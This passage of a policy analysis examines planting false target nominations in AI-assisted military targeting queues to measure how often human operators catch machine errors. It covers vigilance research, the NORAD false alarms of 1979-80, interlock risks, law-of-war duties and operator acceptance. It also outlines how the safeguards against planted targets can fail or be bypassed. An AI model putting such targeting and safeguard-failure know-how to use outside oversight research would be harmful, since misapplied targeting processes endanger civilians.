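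### What feedback teaches

Planted errors give operators prompt, reliable feedback on whether they were right, which their work usually lacks. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) counts this among the benefits of the airport system, because screeners so rarely find real bombs that they would otherwise get almost no feedback.

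The evidence that feedback raises detection during a watch is fairly good but not uniform. Wilkinson's listeners did better with it, and See includes a similar result in her review. At Fort Bliss, Bergum and Lehr gave trainees a green light for each detection and a red one for each miss. Trainees who received this feedback on every signal did best, those who received it on half the signals came second, and those who received none did worst, but the differences were not statistically significant. In a second session without feedback, those who had received it earlier had no significant advantage.

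So the trainees at Fort Bliss seem to have learned nothing lasting from the lights. Noticing an unlit lamp takes little skill, so there is little to learn. Checking a nomination takes more, and an operator who approves a lorry full of pipes and then sees the photograph of workers unloading them might well recognise the next one. The operator would then be better at catching pipe lorries, but might not be better at catching errors caused by outdated records. If the designers reused the same lorry, the measured catch rate would rise even if the operator had only memorised the picture.

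Simulated phishing, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails, is the largest test of this kind of teaching in ordinary work. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. The employees received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Those who fell for an email saw training material, except in a comparison group that received none. The failure rates of trained and untrained employees differed by less than two percentage points on average.

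Most employees spent very little time on the training material, so the trial is better evidence about brief lessons that people can close than about teaching in general. Hospital staff are also trying to read their email, not screen it, whereas checking nominations is a targeting operator's main task. Even so, a force should not assume that a message saying "you missed a planted error" will help operators find errors. A short discussion of the case with an experienced analyst might help more, but it would take two people's time.

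Rewarding operators for high scores could make them less careful once the rewards stop. Bergum and Lehr promised one group of trainees 20 cents for each detection and deducted 20 cents for each miss. These trainees did better than the unpaid group only for the first 20 minutes. In a later session without rewards, they did worse than trainees who had never been paid. A unit that competed for prizes during a month of planted errors might therefore check real nominations less carefully afterward.

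### No warning, a general warning, or a warning each time

A force that plants errors could keep the programme secret from its operators, tell them that planted errors may appear at any time, or announce each session that will contain them.

The programme stays secret from an operator only until their first plant, because they are told about the plant after they make their decision. A unit of ten can therefore give at most ten results from operators who don't know about the programme, and fewer if the operators talk to one another. If they catch eight of the ten plants, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 44% to 97%, which is too wide to be much use to a commander.

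A general warning probably makes people try harder, at least for a time. In one experiment, Bergum and Lehr told 20 trainees that a lieutenant colonel or a master sergeant would occasionally visit to watch them work. Each trainee received about four visits in 135 minutes. They detected significantly more signals than 20 unsupervised trainees, and the difference persisted throughout the session. The colonel had no measurably greater effect than the sergeant. The three most effective measures in the programme of 14 experiments were supervision, rest breaks and having two people watch together.

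The two groups differed in more than whether they expected a check. The visitors pointed out any signals the trainees had missed and stayed in the booth until at least one signal had appeared, so the trainees sometimes worked while an officer watched. The researchers also encouraged the unsupervised group to make themselves comfortable and told them they could do anything that would not interfere with the task. The gap might have been smaller if both groups had received the same instructions. Planted nominations are less intrusive than a colonel in the booth, and operators may get used to them.

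People can know about a testing programme without being able to tell which cases are tests. At Houston's forensic laboratory, analysts recognised only about 6% of the blind samples they completed. Even if they had privately suspected three times as many, more than four-fifths would have passed as ordinary casework. A targeting force can't count on matching this, because its operators may be able to check nominations against other data feeds, which Houston's analysts can't do with their physical samples.

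Announcing each session gives operators much more information. An operator in the invented unit handles about ten nominations a day. If told that one of today's ten is a plant, the operator knows that at least 10% of them are false, even if the machine is wrong only 0.5% of the time. The measured catch rate would then show how well operators find an error they know is there. It could still be useful as an upper limit, since operators who miss 30% of errors when they know one is coming are unlikely to do better on an ordinary day.

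People also ration their effort when they know how long they must keep it up. Bergum and Lehr told some trainees how long their 135-minute watch would last and let them keep their wristwatches on. Their detections rose by 18% between the fourth and final periods, while trainees who did not know the length showed no such recovery. The informed group still tended to do worse overall. If operators knew that errors would be planted only in the first week of each month, they might save their effort for that week.

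For measurement, the best compromise seems to be to tell operators that some errors will be planted, but not which ones. Airports already work this way, since screeners know about projected weapons but must not know when one is coming. Commanders should apply the resulting catch rate only to operators who know they may be tested. Whether operators would accept the arrangement, and what should happen to those who do badly, are separate questions.

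### "It's only a test"

An operator who knows about the programme may assume that a nomination that looks wrong is a plant. The more accurate the machine, the more often this assumption is correct. If 2% of nominations are planted, plants make up about 17% of all false nominations when the machine is wrong 10% of the time, and about 80% when it is wrong 0.5% of the time.

If the operator rejects the nomination anyway, the immediate danger passes, but the cause may remain. Suppose the record calls a school a barracks, and the operator rejects it as an obvious test without telling anyone. The record stays wrong, and next week another unit may receive the same nomination and approve it. This is fairly easy to fix if the system always identifies plants immediately after the decision. If no message appears, the operator knows the error is real, and the force can require a report. Airports have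 a similar rule that staff must search a suspicious bag if the system does not reveal a projection.

A more dangerous habit would be to approve doubtful nominations on the assumption that any false one is a plant and that the interlock will stop it. Operators would need repeated reminders that the interlock stops only planted errors and will not stop the machine's own. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often people in any field fall into either habit, so a pilot programme should ask operators, after each false nomination but before the result appears, whether they think it was a test.

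Suspicious operators could also start looking for artefacts that reveal a planted error, as airport screeners may do, although artefacts appear to have little effect on screeners' scores. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate from a simulated screening task with 83 working screeners that removing the weapons that sit at odd angles to the other items would raise the miss rate at one airport from 11.7% to only 12.8%.

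Operators may also relax after a plant because they do not expect another so soon. A 1963 experiment by McGrath and Harabedian, which Reece describes, shows that people learn the timing of signals. Participants had to report a brighter light or a louder tone. When the gaps between signals were spread evenly between 9 and 300 seconds, people became more likely to detect a signal the longer they had waited for it. When nearly half the gaps were shorter than a minute, people were most likely to detect a signal soon after the last one, and detection became less likely as time passed.

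There is weaker evidence that an artificial signal can have the opposite effect and make people more alert. In a 1968 experiment, Baker and O'Hanlon occasionally showed people a copy of the main display. In two of the three groups that saw it, people were more likely to detect the next real signal. But in those groups two signals always appeared soon after the copy, so Reece suspects that people may have learned from it when to pay attention.

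A planting schedule should therefore be unpredictable. If the software plants exactly two errors in a unit's queue each day, operators who compare notes will know after the second that any further errors are real, or may decide that they can relax until the next morning. If each nomination has an independent 2% chance of being followed by a plant, operators can't use one plant to predict when the next will come. Some days will have no plants and others will have five. Smoothing out these clusters would make the schedule predictable again, though supervisors will be tempted to do it.

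### Separating the measurement from the improvement

The first plant each operator sees gives the purest measurement, because the operator has had no feedback and planting has not yet made false nominations more common in their experience. If the true catch rate is 80%, a force with 500 operators could give each of them one plant and estimate the average rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Each operator would appear only once, so the results would not cluster by operator. But operators talk to each other, so the force would have to deliver all 500 plants within a few days, from a library large enough that one operator's description would not help the next.

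If the programme then continued, the analysts could compare how often operators caught the first, tenth and twentieth plants. Suppose operators caught 70% of first plants and 82% of twentieth ones. The 12-point rise would combine the effects of higher prevalence, feedback, greater effort and familiarity with the library. The designers could separate the effect of familiarity from the others by keeping some types of error out of the library until the end. If operators did equally well on the new and old types, memorised pictures would be unlikely to explain the rise.

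A force could measure how much feedback contributes by giving half its units their scores immediately and the other half theirs at the end of the month, then comparing catch rates. The system would still need to identify each plant as soon as the operator had made a decision, but it could do so without revealing whether the operator was right, as long as the library also contained correct nominations. The message to the delayed group would say only that the item was planted and that the operator should disregard it. Anyone in that group who discovered that a plant was false, perhaps by recognising an old error, would receive the feedback early, so the comparison would probably understate the effect.

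To measure the effect of prevalence, the force could randomly vary the planting rate between units and estimate the catch rate with no planting. That estimate depends heavily on how analysts extrapolate. Suppose the machine is wrong 0.5% of the time, and operators catch 84% of plants when 4% of nominations are planted and 80% when 2% are. A straight line through these points gives 76% at zero planting. But if the catch rate changes by the same amount each time the share of false nominations doubles, the estimate is 69%. A very low planting rate in some units would help analysts choose between these estimates, but those units would produce results slowly. Even telling 80% from 84% takes more than 1,400 plants at each rate.

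Comparison units that receive no plants have no catch rate for them, but analysts can still compare how long operators in both groups spend on each real nomination, which sources they open and how many nominations they reject. If units with plants reject 6% of real nominations and comparison units reject 4%, planting has changed how operators review real nominations. Only an independent check of the rejected nominations would show whether operators in the units with plants caught more machine errors or rejected more valid targets.

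The approvals need checking too, because they contain the errors that operators missed. A separate team could examine a random sample of approved nominations from both sets of units, without knowing which set each came from. This would be laborious because the sample would have to be large. If 2% of approvals were wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20 errors, and a fall to 1% would leave about ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the comparison would measure whether planting reduces the number of wrong targets that operators approve, which is what a commander most wants to know.

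The force should assign units to the two sets at random and keep them there for a long time. Expectations would carry over if it instead switched the same unit between months with plants and months without them, even though switching looks more efficient. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people first trained with frequent signals later did better than people trained with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the later test. A unit that had just finished a month of planting might therefore stay alert for part of the next month, and the comparison would then understate the effect of planting. None of those studies followed targeting operators, so a force would have to find out how quickly their alertness wears off.

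## What could go wrong in a live operation, and what would it cost?

The worst outcome would be that someone attacks a planted target. A good interlock should make that very rare, but test data has entered live military systems before, once when everyone taking part knew a test was under way. Planting targets also routinely takes up staff time and delays decisions.

### The false attack of November 1979

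On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the attack was a test scenario. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident in a memorandum to President Carter, which Odom forwarded to the national security adviser (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

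NORAD's computers sent the warning automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The staff could not immediately tell that it was false, so they began the procedures for a real attack. Ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. So did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although he was not on board. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level.

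Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, caught the error because they had their own direct links to the satellites and radars. Within a minute they noticed that these were working normally and had detected no attack. By Brown's account, a conference of officers dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation says NORAD took eight minutes.

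Software simulating a Soviet attack was testing NORAD's computers when its output somehow moved to the regular warning display. The U.S. Space Force says the test was meant to use an off-line backup system. Investigators tried for four months to reproduce the failure but could not, and Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, repeated the story in his memoirs, but the National Security Archive calls that account a distortion.

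A fault that nobody can reproduce is much harder to fix with confidence than a mistake like loading the wrong tape, which better labels might prevent. Brown nevertheless told Carter that NORAD had eliminated the possibility of a recurrence. Staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned.

### Two more escapes in March 1980

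Less than four months later, test data entered the warning system as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both incidents. On 5 March NORAD was testing PAVE PAWS West, a new radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles that was not yet in operational use. The first two simulations went well, but in the third the radar's computer identified a simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD, where staff recognised the error at once.

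The next day's test involved a warning satellite. The organisers had told all users about it 72 hours in advance, switched on warning lights in the command centre and opened a voice line to everyone involved. Someone at a ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real. The two memoranda in the file differ on whether the original mistake happened in Australia or at a base in the United States. No forces reacted, because everyone involved quickly learned what had happened.

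The test data still got into the live system, but the advance warning made it harmless. A programme of planted nominations can warn only some of the people involved, because operators must not know which nominations are false. It could give the day's list of false nominations to the lawyers, commanders and weapon crews who act after the operator. But if the force also wants to test the lawyers and the commander, it can't warn them either.

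NORAD's long-term remedy was to move testing to another site. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by congressional auditors, puts the cost of a separate facility with equivalent computers at $16 million. NORAD had recommended an isolated test computer before the 1979 incident, but the request failed for lack of funds. This remedy can't work for planted nominations, because they have to appear in the live queue.

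A planted lorry could not cause an alarm on the scale of a missile attack, but it would receive far less scrutiny, because it would be one more item on a list of 100 targets. A false warning of 200 missiles brought senior officers into a conference within minutes, and all of them had a strong reason to look for contradictory evidence. Realism adds to the danger. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, says that the display in 1979 had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack. Only the other sensors contradicted it, and the designers of a good plant will try to remove contradictions that no natural error would have.

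### Where a planted nomination could end up

A plant can do harm in at least five ways, and each safeguard has a weakness:

| What could happen | Main safeguard | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves the plant and it reaches a weapon | An interlock that passes only nominations with proof of being real | Someone sends the coordinates by phone, or staff bypass the interlock because it blocks real targets |
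| Another unit or an ally copies it | The plant appears in one operator's queue, and any message about it carries a test marker | Screenshots, conversation, or receiving software that ignores the marker |
| It diverts a drone or satellite | The system blocks the request and ends the test | The operator makes the request by radio |
| It delays a decision about a real target | A supervisor withdraws all plants when work piles up | The rush starts before the supervisor reacts |
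| It enters data that engineers later use to train the software | Plants stay out of operational records | Backups and exported files that have lost the marker |

An interlock that requires proof will sometimes block a real target. Suppose the invented unit of ten operators approves about 90 of the 98 real nominations it receives each day. If the interlock wrongly blocks one real approval in 1,000, it will hold up about 33 strikes a year. The interlock has to pass real targets reliably as well as block plants, because staff who lose patience may start typing coordinates into the weapon system by hand, and a plant could then get through the same way.

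Corrupted training data is the easiest of the five risks to overlook. If an operator approves a planted nomination and it stays in the records, engineers may mistake it for a confirmed launcher and train the next version of the software on it. The software would then learn to classify a lorry carrying pipes as a launcher. Deleting planted nominations later is unreliable because other people may already have copied the records.

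### Markers that the next computer may not read

Armed forces can already mark data as simulated. Link 16 is a radio network on which American and allied forces share the positions of aircraft, ships and other objects. Its message for reporting an aircraft has separate fields for exercises and simulations. NIEM, a US government data standard, includes *mo:OPEXCodeSimpleType*, which has different codes for real operations, exercises, simulations, tests and training.

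Armed forces also mix simulated and live data on purpose. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Airborne LVC Training* (Call and Lechner, 2018) describes a US Air Force research programme to feed simulated enemies into the systems of flying aircraft, because real aircraft to play the enemy are expensive. Gateways connect the simulated Link 16 traffic to the live network. But those crews know they are on a training flight, whereas targeting operators would be working on a real operation.

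A marker is useful only if the receiving system reads it. *Combinatorial Testing Applied to LINK 16 Standards Conformance Testing* (McLean, 2017) reports US Marine Corps tests of one system that received these messages. The system failed to process the exercise field when another field, which indicates a difference over the object's identity, was also set. Testing each field separately could have missed the fault. The aircraft message has 34 fields with more than 371 million valid combinations, and an earlier test had used seven messages. McLean's team used 285 messages to cover every combination of three field values.

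McLean also says that the Link 16 standard is complicated and sometimes too vague, so people interpret it in different ways. A force that tested its own equipment thoroughly could still send a planted nomination to an ally whose equipment handles the marker differently. The operator's screen must also hide the marker, while every later system must read it. A screenshot of that screen would therefore show the nomination without its marker.

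Two more false alarms, in June 1980, show why a test item should differ from a real one in more than one field. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, traces them to a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. On 3 June the chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews started their engines. When Strategic Air Command phoned, NORAD's staff, who could not see what their own computers were sending, said they had no sign of any missiles.

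NORAD then changed the format of the line checks and installed a display of outgoing messages. A force that plants false nominations would need a similar display, so that someone who knows which nominations were planted that day can see everything that leaves the operators' cell.

That person would also need a list of everyone who had received a plant. On 3 June a command aircraft in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Hart and Goldwater describe an air of confusion even after officers had decided the data was false, and ask whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed false data. An operator who has just learned that one launcher was planted might likewise hesitate over the next, which could be real.

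### When the message fails to appear

Planted test images have disrupted airports when staff did not realise they were tests. In April 2006 a screener in Atlanta saw what looked like a bomb, and the system failed to tell her that it was fictional. According to Schneier's *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation* (2006), staff searched the bags on the belt by hand, found nothing and evacuated the airport. Checkpoints closed for two hours, and the incident affected at least 120 flights, according to AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown*.

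Sometimes screeners' mistakes caused the disruption. The Los Angeles Times' *LAX Terminals Cleared; Security Test Blamed* reports that a screener mistook a projected gun for a real one, which led to a partial evacuation and delayed 15 flights. In late 2004, staff evacuated airports in Chicago, Washington and Miami after screeners changing shifts left stored pictures of weapons open on their machines. SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA Says Screener Goof Caused Evacuation at Chicago Midway* (2004) reports that the authorities first blamed the software. Chicago said it would ask the federal government to pay for the police response.

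These mistakes were costly but fairly safe, because airport staff who think a fictional bomb is real will search the bags and move people away. A targeting operator who thinks a fictional launcher is real may instead try to destroy it. If the message fails to appear after an approval, the interlock should still stop the strike, but the operator may wonder why nothing has happened and phone the coordinates to someone else. As a simple precaution, the operator could acknowledge each message, and the desk that knows about the plants could phone if no acknowledgement arrives within a minute.

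### Time and staff

If each planted nomination takes ten minutes to judge, two a day take 20 minutes, or about 122 hours a year. That is less than half a percent of the working time of ten operators on eight-hour shifts.

Staffing the programme would cost much more. Suppose each plant takes one eight-hour day to find, build and test on other analysts, and the unit uses 730 a year. If every plant is new, making them takes 5,840 hours, a year's work for three to four people. Showing the same 73 plants to all ten operators would reduce that to 584 hours, but operators may warn each other about them.

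The desk that answers requests and can stop a strike must have someone on duty whenever a plant is in the queue. Covering it around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or at least five people. Running the programme only during the day would take fewer staff, but it would not measure how operators perform at night.

Five to nine support staff are hard to justify for ten operators. One desk and one library might be enough for twenty such units, with 200 operators in total, although 40 planted nominations a day would keep the desk busy. On cost alone, planted nominations look more suitable for a large force than for a single unit.

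### Weighing escapes against wrong approvals

Call it an *escape* when an approved plant gets past the interlock. If the unit's operators miss 20% of their 730 plants, they approve 146 a year. If the interlock fails once in 10,000 uses, the expected number of escapes is

730 × 0.2 × 1/10,000 = 0.0146 a year

or about one in 68 years. Twenty such units would have one about every three and a half years. The risk depends on the total number of plants, so a single audit with 246 of them has an expected 0.005 escapes, however many units share them. An escape does not always lead to a strike, since the lawyers or the commander may still stop it.

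If the machine made ten errors a day of its own, and the programme helped raise the operators' catch rate for them from 80% to 85%, the unit would approve about 180 fewer wrong targets a year (10 × 365 × 0.05). Avoided errors would outnumber escapes by about 12,500 to one. A commander may reasonably think it worse to hit a target that the force itself invented, but the programme would still prevent more harm than it caused unless the commander thought it thousands of times worse.

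All of these inputs are invented. By this calculation, planting nominations is worthwhile even without an interlock, because 146 approved plants is still fewer than 180, but no sensible commander would accept that. The benefit comes entirely from the assumed gain of five points, so that assumption is the main source of doubt about the result.

### What would reverse the result

The interlock's failure rate is also hard to establish. By the statistical rule of three, a force would need 30,000 trials without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. A year of live use provides only 146 trials. Even if no false nomination escaped in that year, the true rate could be as high as 2%, or about three escapes a year. Engineers could run the 30,000 trials on a copy of the system, but those trials would not cover the risk of an operator passing on a false target by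 phone.

Failures may also come in groups. If a software update removes the proof check, every approved plant will get through until someone notices. The invented unit approves about three plants a week, so one week without the check could produce about three escapes.

The programme has less benefit when the machine is very accurate. If only 0.1% of real nominations are false, the unit receives about 36 false ones a year, and raising the catch rate by five percentage points prevents fewer than two wrong approvals. If the interlock failed more than about once in 80 uses, escapes would then outnumber the wrong approvals prevented.

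Delays may do more harm than escapes. Each plant occupies an operator for ten minutes. If one plant in 1,000 delays a decision long enough that people die, the unit can expect 0.73 such cases a year, 50 times the expected number of escapes. The true rate could be close to zero in planned targeting but much higher during a rush, so there is good reason to withdraw plants automatically when the queue reaches a set length. The people who proposed reliance drills would go further and keep the drills out of live military operations entirely.

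Over-rejection could cancel the benefit even without an accident. The unit receives about 88 correct nominations a day. If the programme makes operators more suspicious and they reject one more in every hundred of these, the force loses about 320 valid targets a year in exchange for 180 fewer wrong ones. Some commanders would accept that trade, especially if the wrong targets were likely to be civilians, but others would not.

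Finally, the five-point gain may never happen. Planting may make operators somewhat more alert, but a lasting improvement probably depends on a commander who acts on the results by slowing the queue, adding staff, retraining people or changing what the screen shows. Even then, the gain might be small, as it was in the hospital phishing trial. In the invented unit, a two-point gain would prevent about 73 wrong approvals a year, but the unit could not confirm even a five-point gain within a year. If the commander would not act on a bad result, the programme is unlikely to prevent enough errors to justify even a small risk of an escape.

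## Would it be lawful, and would operators and commanders accept it?

Planting false nominations is probably lawful in planned targeting if the force can keep them away from weapons and from the records used for real attacks. No treaty rule, and no publicly known American or British policy, seems to require armed forces to measure how often their operators catch errors. Whether operators and commanders would accept this probably depends mostly on who sees the scores and how they use them.

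### What the law of war requires

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which added rules on protecting civilians to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United Kingdom has ratified the treaty, on the understanding that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts that customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, requires it to take feasible precautions.

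Article 57 covers checking the target but does not mention testing the people who check it. Article 36 applies earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must then determine whether using it would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Article 36 does not require the state to keep measuring afterwards. However, a lawyer may have approved a targeting system partly because a person would check every nomination. If planted nominations later showed that operators caught only 40% of errors, the state would have good reason to repeat the review.

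### Does the duty to verify support planting or forbid it?

Nobody seems to have published a legal analysis of planted nominations, so the arguments on both sides have to be inferred from the treaty.

The argument for planting false nominations is that a commander who relies on an operator's approval should know how reliable it is. The operating log doesn't show this, and a commander who could find out with modest effort but chooses not to will struggle to claim that they did everything feasible to verify targets. The argument is especially strong if there are warning signs, such as operators approving targets every few seconds. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, which is broader than the duty to verify each target.

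This is a good argument for measuring the catch rate somehow, but it doesn't show that a force must plant false nominations in live operations. A force that had measured the rate in a realistic exercise could reasonably say that it had done what was feasible.

The argument against planting is that a force must verify every target it attacks, and planting false targets deliberately misleads the person who verifies them. Real nominations also wait while the operator studies a false one. If the designers have altered a record about a real place, the operator may rely on that false information when judging the building next door. The force would also be in a weak legal position if a plant got past the interlock and someone attacked it. The law generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time, so an honest mistake is not normally a violation. But here the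 force would have known that the target was false and hidden this from the person deciding.

If the interlock works, approving a planted nomination does not lead to an attack, so there is no real target to verify. The remaining legal problems are the lost time and any false data that spreads, and a well-designed programme can limit both. A false label on an occupied civilian lorry would be the hardest plant to defend, because the force would rely on the interlock to protect someone it knew to be a civilian.

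### What American and British policy says

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) may not cover the software that makes nominations. It applies to "semi-autonomous" weapon systems, including those that cue potential targets to an operator who decides which to engage. But it excludes anything that is not a weapon system, and a targeting platform might not count as one if the missiles belong to another unit. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software-driven *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. DiNapoli also sees a gap in the regulation of AI used to develop targets.

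If the directive does apply, it gives the Pentagon some authority to measure operators. The director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees realistic testing, sets standards for collecting data and monitoring systems after they enter service. The part of the military that owns a system must arrange monitoring to detect changes in its design or surroundings that require further tests. The directive also defines "failure" to include human error and faulty interaction between people and machines, so an operator's approval of a false nomination could count as a failure. A determined test director could probably use these provisions to require a catch rate, but the directive does not mention one.

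A stricter provision requires a process for monitoring changes in the operating environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. It comes closest to requiring a force to measure how well operators check the machine's output, but it applies only to autonomous weapons that need approval from senior officials before they enter service. Semi-autonomous weapons, which depend most on those checks, don't need that approval and so are exempt.

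Two other provisions could make planting harder. The directive requires data sources that relevant personnel can understand and audit, and an operator cannot fully understand a source that contains a planted falsehood. A supporter could reply that the staff who run the test can audit the source at any time and that the operator learns the truth right after deciding. Commanders must also use systems in line with their design, testing and certification, so they probably couldn't add false nominations on their own. The software that inserts them would probably count as a modification, which requires a legal review.

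The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which made the update due by 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending on 24 July, and no new version appears to be public. The Pentagon could use the annual reviews to add a rule on measuring operators' performance.

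Even the existing guidance on monitoring does not always reach the people building the systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a 14 October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional auditor. The GAO surveyed one official from each of ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo encourages such monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the memo was not a formal department instruction and that some projects were at an early stage.

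The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on AI, JSP 936, sets general requirements for making AI systems dependable throughout their lives. These are broad enough to allow for measuring operators, but they do not require planting false nominations.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Position on measuring operators in use |
|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | States that ratified the treaty; similar customary duties bind others | Silent, though one can infer a duty to measure in some way |
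| Article 36 | States that ratified the treaty | Silent once the state has adopted the weapon |
| Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense | Permits it, and the test director could probably require it |
| 2021 memo on responsible AI | Guidance for the US Department of Defense | Encourages monitoring of the technology |
| JSP 936 | UK Ministry of Defence | Seems to permit it without requiring planted errors |

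### When does a test become research on people?

Armed forces regularly test their personnel without asking for consent, but research on people usually needs an ethics review and often consent. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A unit that plants false nominations to find out whether its own operators need help is probably doing quality control, but it would probably be doing research if it randomly assigned operators to see them at different rates to learn how their rarity affects human attention. The rules also exclude operational activities that an agency has authorised in support of defence missions, so the Pentagon would have considerable say over what counts as research.

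The airport study by Buser and colleagues shows how one set of data can serve both quality control and research. The airport ran threat image projection as part of its normal security work, and screeners knew that it monitored their performance. The researchers obtained approval from their university's ethics board to analyse the results for general lessons about the method. A military could likewise run the programme as quality control and seek approval before researchers used the records.

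Comparing units that receive planted nominations with units that don't would be harder to justify as quality control, particularly if the force planned to publish the results. US federal rules sometimes let researchers withhold information from participants when the risk is minimal and the study would otherwise be impracticable. But a separate law bars the Pentagon, with narrow exceptions, from funding research on a person as an "experimental subject" without advance informed consent. Lawyers would have to decide whether the comparison counted as such research. The safest course would be to ask operators to agree beforehand to receive some false nominations over the next six months, without telling them which ones.

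Consent means little when a person's commanding officer asks for it. Someone outside the chain of command should therefore invite operators to take part, and those who decline should suffer no penalty. Voluntary participation may bias the result, since operators who doubt their own ability may be the most likely to refuse. A mandatory audit avoids that bias, which is a practical reason to keep the basic measurement separate from any experiment.

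Research rules might not cover the people in most danger. The driver of a lorry falsely labelled as a target might not count as a research subject, because the researchers are studying the operator. An ethics board should consider the risk to the driver anyway.

### What operators could object to

Airports show that planted errors can become a routine part of work, but also that employers soon attach consequences to the scores. Buser and colleagues, citing 2017 work by the airport security ethnographer Bassetti, report that the European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a threshold. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

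Those consequences can rest on weak evidence, because screeners may see too few projections for a reliable individual score. By 2019, this was true of most screeners at the airport in the study. The long use of projected weapons also doesn't show that screeners consider the practice fair, because they can't opt out and keep the job. Nobody seems to have surveyed targeting personnel about planted nominations, so we mostly have to infer what they and their commanders might object to.

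Operators may see a plant as entrapment, because a colleague has built something false to try to fool them while they do a job in which mistakes kill people. The best answer is to tell operators before the programme starts that it will include false nominations, what kinds of error these may contain, who will see the results, and that experienced analysts have shown each error can be caught. Notice may raise the scores somewhat, but a secret programme would damage trust as soon as the first operator learned of it. A plant also differs from entrapment in the usual sense, in which someone pressures a person into wrongdoing, because operators only have to do their normal job.

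Operators might also worry about being blamed for an unreliable machine's errors. A statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places responsibility for the lawful use of AI tools on "the human operator and the chain of command". An operator who has seconds to judge each nomination could reasonably object to carrying that responsibility. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns against using a human reviewer to deflect accountability for an automated system's decisions.

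The force could answer this by scoring the unit and reporting the conditions alongside the score. Suppose a unit catches 90% of plants when each operator judges ten nominations an hour, but only 60% at 40 an hour. A commander who saw only the combined rate of 75% might blame the operators, whereas seeing both rates would suggest slowing the queue or adding staff. Scoring the unit also avoids judging individuals on too few plants.

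A promise not to punish single misses would matter even to excellent operators. In the invented unit used for the earlier calculations, each operator sees about 73 planted nominations a year, so one who catches 95% of them will still miss three or four. If each miss led to a reprimand, operators would have good reason to reject anything doubtful, and the force would lose valid targets.

Punishing operators for rejecting too many nominations would push them to approve more. The EDPS says that people may be reluctant to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. A force should therefore measure both wrong approvals and wrong rejections without penalising individuals for either. It could still discipline someone for serious misconduct, such as approving nominations without looking at them, but it should prove the misconduct from ordinary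 records.

The strain on operators is harder to deal with. An operator who approves a planted target learns minutes later that they would have sent a missile at a builder's lorry. Some would take this as a useful warning, but others might lose sleep or hesitate over the next real target. The message should explain the error plainly, and the operator should be able to talk to someone who has no influence over their career. A badly shaken operator should also be able to leave the queue for a while without telling the whole cell why. No study has measured how targeting personnel react to this kind of news, so a pilot should stop if it causes more distress than expected.

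### What commanders could object to

A commander may object that every planted nomination delays real work, and current American policy treats delay itself as a danger. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of counter-drone equipment. Under the memo, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo does not apply to targeting software, but it shows how a request for extra checks might be received.

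The commander should therefore be able to suspend planting at once, without asking permission. A commander might use this power whenever the scores looked bad. To limit this, each suspension could expire after 24 hours unless the commander renewed it, and the unit could report with its results how much of the time planting was suspended. Readers could then easily see that a 90% catch rate from a unit that suspended planting during every busy period covered only its quieter periods.

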